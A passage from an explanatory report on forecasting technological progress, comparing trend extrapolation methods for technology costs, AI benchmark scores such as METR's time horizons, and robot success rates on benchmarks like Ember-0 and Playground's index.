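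Total production is a running sum, so it smooths out swings in annual output and rises almost steadily with time. For solar panels, the two rules gave nearly equal yearly declines in the logarithm of cost, 0.1209 and 0.1213. Wright's law, which relates cost to total production, can be estimated precisely only if production has grown unevenly, and it seldom has. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier comparison by Alberth (2008) found experience curves vastly superior to time trends. They also warn that lower costs may increase production, rather than the reverse, since cheaper products sell more.

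Newer studies focus more on the form of the curve. *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost projections for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, depend on whether forecasters assume that experience with one design or in one region lowers costs everywhere or only for that design or region. The projections differ materially even when the learning rate is identical. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares four rules for forecasting the non-panel costs of solar installations. It rejects estimating a separate Wright exponent for each country in favour of pooling countries, which makes sense when each country has little data.

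Pooling does not protect a forecast against a break in the trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits Wright's law to the cost of launching cargo into orbit and finds that, around 2010, costs began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. A forecast based on the earlier slope would have predicted too little progress. The new slope implies a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year.

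### Models against experts

Many forecasts of new technologies come from asking specialists. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. It checks both kinds against actual costs in 2019, using forecasts that started at most ten years earlier.

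The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which looks overconfident given the experts' record.

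But both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, with median forecasts for 2019 that were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years. If so, the six results are closer to one failure with a shared cause than to six independent ones. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries were still too pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much.

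This evidence does not justify correcting every trend forecast upwards. In Farmer and Lafond's much wider sample, forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias in either direction, and progress over long horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

Experts may still be useful for describing a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be customised for each site, then assigned each part a range of learning rates observed in similar technologies. In a retrospective check on onshore wind and two forms of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method is similar to forecasting from a comparable group, and could help when a technology is too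 new to have a trend.

### Curves of performance

Direct tests on performance are less common. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes one by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the data from 2014 to 2018 fell within the prediction intervals. But this was an easy test, because it used more than four decades of data to forecast only four years.

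A more general approach uses a field's patents to estimate how fast its technology improves. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a correlation of 0.76 between yearly improvement in performance and a measure of how important and immediate a field's patents were. The measure appeared to predict improvement more than ten years ahead. This correlation accounts for about 58% of the variance in improvement rates between fields, but it is little help in predicting when any one field will speed up or stall. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, have since published performance records and patent data that others can use for such tests.

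*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) is closer to the problem of forecasting a frontier series, because it tests forecasts of whether the best available performance on a given capability would advance in a particular year. The test covers 2005 to 2023, with 2,393 predictions per model. The simpler model used four facts about the frontier's own history. Adding twenty indicators of the products on the market made the forecasts worse in most years, and the higher probabilities were too high. Nagy and colleagues got the same result with the rule that combined time and production. When records are short, extra inputs often make a model's forecasts worse even though they improve its fit to past data.

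### From unit costs to success rates

Forecasting errors could be larger for robot scores than for these cost records because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and its ceiling is lower if some tasks are out of reach. Unit costs have no fixed lower limit above zero, although materials can set a practical floor.

Past technology records also differ from robot tests in how long their units of measurement last. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies whose unit had stayed the same for at least ten years. A kilowatt-hour meant the same thing in 1980 and 2010, but models may saturate a robot test in less than a year. Even the cost records are imperfect, because the quality of a television set changes greatly from one decade to another. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would probably have made their forecasts more accurate.

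The measured errors may be too small for a technology whose success is still uncertain, because of how the sample was selected. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to remove. Many of the series also came from published studies of experience curves, which researchers are more likely to write about products that follow such a curve.

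Still, these studies provide something that robot tests are too young to supply, namely the sizes of thousands of real forecasting errors. They also confirm that errors accumulate over time, which makes a large difference for the five invented robot scores in the previous section. A random walk in log-odds gives almost the same central forecasts as the fitted line, but much wider intervals:

| Forecast | Fitted line | Random walk | Random walk with squared errors doubled |
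|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 60 to 89% | 42 to 94% | 27 to 97% |
| Three years ahead | 90 to 99% | 50 to 99.9% | 19 to 99.98% |

The last column applies the correction needed for Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Nobody knows whether robot scores need it too. The random walk may also overstate the uncertainty in forecasts of robot scores, because it treats every shock as lasting, while luck in testing one model does not carry over to the next. If each of the five scores came from 100 trials, chance alone would make the changes between them vary by about 0.35 in log-odds, more than the 0.28 observed. The estimated drift also depends only on the first and last scores, so a lucky final test would raise the whole forecast. Retesting the latest model would reduce this problem, as it does for record-setters.

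Robot success rates become more comparable to technology costs as robots become reliable. When the success rate is near 100%, its log-odds nearly equal the negative logarithm of the failure rate. If the tasks stay the same, failures per thousand trials can keep halving for years, as a unit cost can. The cost per completed task is even more comparable to a unit cost.

Robot forecasters could also use the pooling method, estimating a common volatility *K* from many robot tests instead of from three or four changes in one series. This would remove the factor (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). For a forecast five steps ahead from three past changes, the expected squared error would be 13.3 times *K*², whereas estimating *K* from that series alone gives no finite value.

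## Whether dates, compute or data predict later AI scores

Time and total production predicted technology costs almost equally well. Forecasters can predict an AI model's score from its release date, its compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), the amount of its training data, or its score on a general measure of ability. Most backtests so far cover language models on text and software tests, and the evidence on robots comes mainly from experiments with training data.

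### Six methods on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best scores on six text benchmarks. Two fit an S-curve directly from release date or compute to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general ability, using only record-setting models, and then fit an S-curve from ability to the benchmark score, using every model.

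One ability measure was a model's rating from people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. The other was the general factor, a combination of benchmark scores weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In earlier research, the general factor accounted for about 80% of that variation.

The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. These were the typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points:

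| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the chatbot rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting ability from the date and then converting it to a score does not change the shape of the forecast, because a straight line followed by a logistic curve is still a straight line in log-odds against the date. The extra step probably helps by making more data usable. Weaker models help to show how ability translates into scores, and only the link between date and ability depends on the few record-setters. A robot forecaster could likewise use weaker robot policies, which a series of only frontier models leaves out.

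Release date predicts scores well only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including small ones, release date had the largest error (14.6 points) and the general factor had the smallest (6.8). The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Some test periods lasted only two months and contained few record-setting models, so the difference between errors of 8.2 and 9.5 points means little.

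Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They used the chatbot rating because few of the newest models had all the scores needed to calculate the general factor. For early 2026, they predicted 54 or 55% for models in a simple set-up and 85 to 87% for models with the best surrounding software.

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, close to the best published result at the turn of the year, so the higher forecast was about five points too high. The lower forecast was nearly 20 points too low, as Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on a public leaderboard that runs every model through the same minimal software. That software differed from the researchers' own, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. The researchers had warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem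 at length before answering. Newer models also depended less on the software around them, so scores from the two set-ups were much closer than the forecasts implied.

The forecast date for reaching 90% was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported a score above 90% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a third test, which covers machine-learning research, Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, and their interval for when AI would match the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

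### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark that saturates within a year or two leaves a short series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined many such series together. It assumes that model *m* gets this score on benchmark *b*:

score = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted *C*, *D* and *α* together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that never took the same benchmark, through other models that share benchmarks with both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set *D* to 0 and *α* to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of everyday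 reasoning.

Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended that trend to forecast an ability of about 4.4 units in October 2028. They also related ability to the time horizon, METR's measure of task length, and converted the 2028 forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

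Part of this forecast can already be checked. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of 0.55 units a year for 15 months gives a time horizon of about 38 hours in November 2026. The interval for the slope gives a range of 24 to 66 hours. METR's figure that month was up to 27 hours, which is within the range but somewhat below the central estimate.

Ho and colleagues ran a backtest from September 2024, a deliberately difficult starting point because reasoning models arrived soon after. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Across the whole record, the best-fitting break came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Converted to time horizons, a forecast that kept the old slope would have been too low by a factor of about 3.5 after one year.

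Recognising such a break at the time is harder. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. Another break may have followed the one in 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of the gain, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

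On the same scale, compute alone explains only part of the gain in ability. Within three families of Llama models, each trained by a fixed recipe, ability rose by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase in compute. Better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year even at constant compute, more than half of the frontier's yearly gain. A forecaster who knew future compute exactly would still have to estimate algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues' estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute required range from no reduction to fiftyfold a year. Release dates capture both kinds of progress, as long as both continue at their old pace. They are also easier to obtain, since most leading developers no longer publish their compute.

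### METR's time horizon as a live test

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks, fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people, and found the task length at which success fell to 50%. The seven-month doubling time came from models released between 2019 and early 2025.

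The study also raised the possibility that progress had sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. That estimate rested on only six data points, as the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) points out. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

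The leading model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Extending that figure by 20 months at different rates gives these forecasts:

| Doubling time assumed in March 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast divided by the 27 hours measured |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 0.25 |
| 5 months | 15 hours | 0.55 |
| 4 months | 30 hours | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 95 hours | 3.5 |

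The published seven-month line was too low by a factor of four. It would have reached 27 hours in early 2028, more than a year late. The faster rate was right, and the middle of its range was very close, but the range ran from 15 to 95 hours, and in March 2025 there was little reason to be confident in the middle.

Forecasters who started again from newer models did better. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra responded with *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The 27 hours measured in November was close to her January median. Even the old seven-month doubling time, applied to the five-hour starting point, would have given somewhat under 20 hours, a much smaller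 error than that of the line drawn in March 2025.

The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons depends on both the period measured and the tasks used. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the older models' horizons shrank and the recent ones' grew. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by more than a third and that of another by more than half, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Combining scores from two versions of a robot test risks the same kind of shift.

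Long tasks are also hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Errors in the human times could therefore explain the fourfold miss only if they differ between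 short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such a difference.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the speed-up that METR first suspected may have come from the measure. The later rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is above that range.

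A correct forecast of the time horizon can still mislead readers about how well AI does real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from general ability scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks were messier and some may have been impossible, but a difference of that size would be much larger than the fourfold error in the trend.

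### Robot data

Neither Pimpale and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues included tests of a robot body. Robot researchers have mostly studied a different predictor, training data, by training similar policies on varying amounts of it. They usually look for a power law:

*E* = *A* × *D*^(−*α*)

*E* is the error, *D* the amount of data and *A* a constant. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−*α*), and cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(1/*α*) times as much data. That is 100 times as much if the exponent *α* is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if it is 0.25.

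*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most thorough of these experiments. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and arranging a computer mouse in up to 32 environments. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations and over 15,000 real trials, and it tested policies in environments and with objects that were not in the training data. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Adding demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, and the researchers recommend about 50 per environment.

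With that recipe, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies to succeed about 90% of the time on two new tasks in unfamiliar places. But the experiment covered only five doublings, from 1 environment to 32. Even with an exponent of 0.5, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% would take about 3,200 environments, far outside that range.

Physical Intelligence ran a similar test of π0.5 in 2025, training versions on data from 3 to 104 locations. Success in unfamiliar homes kept rising, and at around 100 locations it approached that of a policy trained in the test homes. That policy's success rate is a rough limit on what more homes could add with the same model and tasks, which extrapolating the rising curve alone would not have shown.

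In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) pooled 327 papers and found power laws in data, model size and compute, with robot performance improving notably faster than language performance. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put the data exponent at 0.095, so doubling the data cuts prediction error by about 6%. The robotics exponents are a weaker guide than Lin and colleagues' experiment because the pooled papers used different tasks and success rules, and researchers may seldom publish experiments in which more data did not help.

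The largest range comes from the company Generalist AI, which trained GEN-0 (2025) on 270,000 hours of real manipulation and reported a power law between the amount of data and the error in predicting a robot's next movement. Model size also mattered. A version with one billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while versions with seven billion or more kept improving. But a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, because a policy can match the demonstrations closely for a minute and then drop the cup.

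Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026), which used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video for training, found that prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled. Lower prediction error went with better performance on a real robot hand. The error cannot keep falling by a constant amount per doubling, because it would eventually drop below zero. A power law, which approaches zero without reaching it, can be hard to distinguish from this trend within the range of the data and still give a very different forecast beyond that range.

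These laws don't include time, so forecasting when the error will reach a given level also requires predicting how fast the data will grow. If the data double every *T* months and the error follows a power law with exponent *α*, the error halves every *T*/*α* months. For example, with data doubling every six months and an exponent of 0.25, the error halves every two years. Sahal found the same relation between Wright's law and Moore's.

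Steady exponential growth is itself an assumption. When Generalist AI announced GEN-0, it was adding about 10,000 hours of data a week. Suppose the exponent is 0.25, a value chosen here only for illustration:

| Growth from 270,000 hours | Data after one year | Error left | Data after three years | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours every week | 0.8 million hours | 76% | 1.8 million hours | 62% |
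| Same rate at first, then compounding | 1.9 million hours | 62% | 87 million hours | 24% |

Both rows start at the same speed and use the same law, but after three years the error in one is more than twice the error in the other. The 87 million hours equal about 10,000 years of continuous recording, so the compounding forecast depends on how many people and machines a company can put to work.

A data law also assumes that the same kind of system stays in the lead, but general language models led Playground's robot index by November 2026. The number of hours of robot demonstrations would have given no reason to expect that, just as a trend drawn in September 2024 could not account for reasoning models.

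### Extrapolation against first principles

Erdil (2025), in the Epoch AI newsletter article *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters rely too heavily on what AI can do now. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI already does with at least minimal competence, but fails for tasks that AI can barely do, and that those tasks hold most of the future economic value. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out question answering, programming and mathematics.

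Erdil gives robotics as an example of where linear extrapolation would mislead. Systems scored so poorly in March 2025 that a linear trend might have put saturation decades or centuries away. Erdil instead reasons from the resources the human brain uses, and estimates that a brain-like system needs about 10^15 operations a second to run and 10^24 operations to train. Developers can already supply that much computation, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil takes 10^45 operations as an upper limit on what evolution used to find one.

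Developers had so far spent perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations in total. If the required amount is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between that total and 10^45, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, giving a chance of up to about 20% of reaching it. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

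Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made nearly the opposite complaint in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He argues that people see AI's current mistakes and conclude that progress has stalled, much as many dismissed the pandemic in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling. He extended METR's trend and scores on a test of professional work to predict that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

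By METR's measure, Opus 4.6 fulfilled the eight-hour prediction early, in February 2026. Extrapolating the trend was also more accurate than at least one forecast based on the causes of progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to scale up the training method behind the recent gains, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026. The prediction about experts has less support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

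Forecasters have also erred by expecting scores above the trend. The scenario *AI 2027* required 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75%, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread.

Erdil's argument explains the autumn of 2026 in robotics better than any trend line through earlier robot scores. It also suggests that scientific reasoning will come before movement and perception, because evolution has had far longer to find efficient algorithms for those two. The results so far fit that order, since software time horizons passed a full day while no model could load a simulated washing machine. But the brain calculation gives a probability for human-level AI in general, not a date for folding shirts or stacking shelves. It also depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

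For someone forecasting robot performance, much of the dispute depends on whether a task has scores that can be extrapolated. The two Ember-0 scores give a slope, although it is open to dispute. On that test's T-shirt task, however, every score before GPT-6.2 Astra's was zero, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so no line could have predicted the first success. Some policies may have improved while still scoring zero. With 30 trials per task, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, and a policy that improved from 1% to 2% would score zero both times in about 40% of cases. Partial credit, or separate success rates for grasping the shirt and spreading it, would give the forecaster usable scores sooner.

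## Robot test scores from one model generation to the next

Forecasters need successive models tested in the same way to extrapolate robot ability. By late 2026, only a few such series existed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had tested their own models, and two companies, XDOF and Playground, had compared models from several developers.

### Anthropic's models on simulated robots

In Anthropic's robot tests of July 2026, Berman and colleagues compared six Claude models with six from other developers. Their composite score, a normalised average over nearly all the robot bodies and tasks, rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, which came out about eleven months later.

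The composite leaves out eleven navigation tasks, in which the model steered a robot dog by sending speed and direction commands to a ready-made walking policy. Scores on these tasks jumped from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and again from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, but hardly changed in between. Opus 4.6 scored about 40 out of 100 at best, and Mythos Preview scored 54. A line through the scores of the three models between the jumps would have predicted almost no gain from Mythos Preview.

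Scores on individual tasks changed a lot despite the plateau. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, and 11 points higher at finding its way back to the start. But it scored only 3% when invisible walls blocked the path, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. Berman and colleagues interpret these differences as a change in the kinds of mistakes the models make. Some of the differences may be luck, because 100 trials across eleven tasks is only about nine per task.

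The later jump depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. Mythos Preview scored 54.1 at the highest reasoning setting but 40.2 at a low one, about the same as Opus 4.6's best score.

In kitchen tasks with a robot arm, even the order of the models changed with the control method. When the models moved the arm directly, Mythos Preview did best but completed only 5.5% of trials, and several models completed none. Berman and colleagues then gave the models a cursor to move over the camera image to identify objects and read distances. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, a much larger gain than all the model generations since Opus 4 had produced without the cursor.

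The models could also supervise a ready-made vision-language-action (VLA) model, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. Mythos Preview did worse at this than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode too many good proposals, and every language model did worse than the VLA model alone. On three new tasks that the VLA model never completed, however, only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of trials. The trend across one developer's models can therefore end in a rise or a fall, depending on how the models are connected to the robot.

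### Four versions of Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind introduced its vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics in early 2025. Parada (2025) announced the next version that September in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*. Version 2 followed in July 2026 and version 2.5 in November.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body for work at a table, while version 2 could also make it walk, crouch and stretch. A related model that runs on the robot itself could adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A trend line can't include these major advances because the earlier versions have no scores for walking to a shelf.

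DeepMind published success rates for individual tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review of those figures by the software vendor eesel AI, lists a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper. With a five-fingered hand, the robot sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of trials and screwed in a light bulb in 36%. An average across such tasks would depend heavily on how many used the five-fingered hand.

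凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. DeepMind reported relative gains in success rate of 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and said the robot worked 20 to 30% faster.

A gain of that size would lift the 40% for sealing a bag to between 52% and 80%, but insertion, already at 89.6%, could not rise by even 30%. The same relative gain can also represent very different amounts of progress. Going from 10% to 13% multiplies the odds of success by 1.3, while going from 75% to 97.5% multiplies them by 13. Without the success rates themselves, a forecaster can't plot version 2.5 on the same line as version 2, and the 96% DeepMind reported from a pilot at Mercedes-Benz is for a different task.

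### The same sixteen tasks, eleven weeks apart

XDOF, which builds infrastructure for robot developers, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same tasks in its Ember-0 test, so the rise in score from 19.6% to 41.2% does not come from a change of test. If each model had the full 480 trials, luck would seldom change the difference between their scores by more than about six points, which is too little to explain the 21.6-point gain on these tasks.

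The improvement was also fairly broad. 量子位 reports that the largest gain came in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10% to 90%. Since each task counts equally, that task accounts for five of the 21.6 points. The other fifteen tasks still improved by nearly 18 points on average. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out the T-shirt.

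Speed improved less. The average wait for the next set of movements fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 seconds, and the arm could not adjust its grip while it waited. Anyone forecasting robots' ability to do paid work would need a separate trend for speed, because a robot could reach a high success rate on Ember-0 and still be far too slow for the job.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

Ember-0 compares the two models well, but two points say nothing about scatter. Playground, which also evaluates models for developers on request, gets a longer series by combining results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. If policy A has rating *R*_A and policy B has rating *R*_B, then

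odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark = 10^((*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of getting the higher score. A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, and each further doubling of the odds adds about another 120 points.

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has 2,051. The gap of about 800 points corresponds to odds of roughly 100 to 1.

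Playground's two trends are exponential curves fitted to the record ratings. In the two-year trend, the odds double every five months, which adds about 290 points a year. In the trend since 1 September, they double every five weeks, which adds about 1,250 points a year.

Progress also sped up on other measures from the same benchmarks. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, there was no measurable progress during that year, but the best policy's odds of success rose 21-fold in the following three months.

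### Outscoring a rival and finishing a task

In November 2026, the best language model fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots. It took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees per completed task. Playground's forecasts for the year ahead are that about nine in ten of these tasks will be completed at the faster pace and about a quarter at the slower one.

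Multiplying today's odds of finishing a task by the growth in the rating odds would be the wrong way to get these forecasts. That method would turn a 10% success rate (odds of 1 to 9) into 37% after a year at the slower pace, because 2.4 doublings multiply the odds by 5.3. After a year at the faster pace, 10.4 doublings would multiply the odds by about 1,350 and give a success rate of 99%.

A policy's odds of outscoring another can be very high even when both usually fail. On RoboLab, a robot benchmark run by NVIDIA, π0 completed 27 of 420 trials, or 6.4%. Suppose a new policy had a true success rate of 12% on the same tasks. If luck in the trials were the only uncertainty, its odds of getting the higher score over 420 trials would be about 400 to 1, but its odds of finishing a task would be only double π0's. Running more trials would raise the odds of outscoring π0 further, even with both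 policies unchanged.

Playground's forecasts suggest a gentler conversion from ratings to task success. Going from a 10% success rate to 25% multiplies the odds of finishing a task by 3, and going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81. Both forecasts fit a rule in which the odds of finishing a task rise about fourfold for every tenfold rise in the odds of outscoring a rival. In log-odds, task success moves about 0.63 times as far as the rating. This factor gives success rates of 24% and 91%, close to the forecasts of 25% and 90%.

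The factor is inferred from rounded figures, but Ember-0 gives a rough check. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 317 points above GPT-6 Astra's, so the odds of outscoring a rival rose 6.2-fold. The rule predicts that the odds of finishing a task would rise 3.2-fold, and on Ember-0 they rose 2.9-fold. But the rule may not hold over a whole year, because the faster forecast applies it across more than 1,200 points, while the gap between π0 and today's leader is only 800.

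The time and cost forecasts require less guesswork. The 30 minutes and $115 per completed task evidently cover about ten attempts, nine of them failures, so each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12. If nearly every attempt succeeds, a completed task takes about that much time and money too. Playground's forecast of 3 minutes and $12 therefore includes no improvement in speed or price per attempt, although both have been improving.

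### Two releases behind the steep line

Six models have held the record since the start of September. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, MWA-Phoenix and SLA-Preview all had odds of around 20 to 1 of beating π0. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1 eight days later.

Those last two releases added 281 points, nearly three quarters of the roughly 380 gained over Playground's three months. Between GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September and 8 November, the record rose by 36 points. At that rate the odds would double about every seven months, slower than the two-year trend. A forecaster who updated the line the day before Claude Fable 5.2 came out would have seen no acceleration since GPT-6 Astra.

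We can estimate the uncertainty with the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. The five steps between the six record-holders average 63 points, with a standard deviation of about 71. If steps continue at about 24 a year, the rating would rise by about 1,540 points over the next year, with a 95% margin of about 2,350 points either way. This range includes no progress, the 290 points of the two-year trend and the 1,250 points of the steep one. The six releases alone are not enough to tell which pace will continue.

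This autumn's scores are better evidence of a jump in ability than of a lasting change in its rate of growth. Two rival companies broke the record by large margins within eight days, which is unlikely to be a fluke of one model's trials. The OpenAI model that did so also doubled its predecessor's success rate on Ember-0. Playground's slower forecast already includes the jump, because it starts from GPT-6.2 Astra's level and then returns to the old pace. The faster forecast requires gains as large as this autumn's to continue throughout the year.

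### What a forecaster could have known in August

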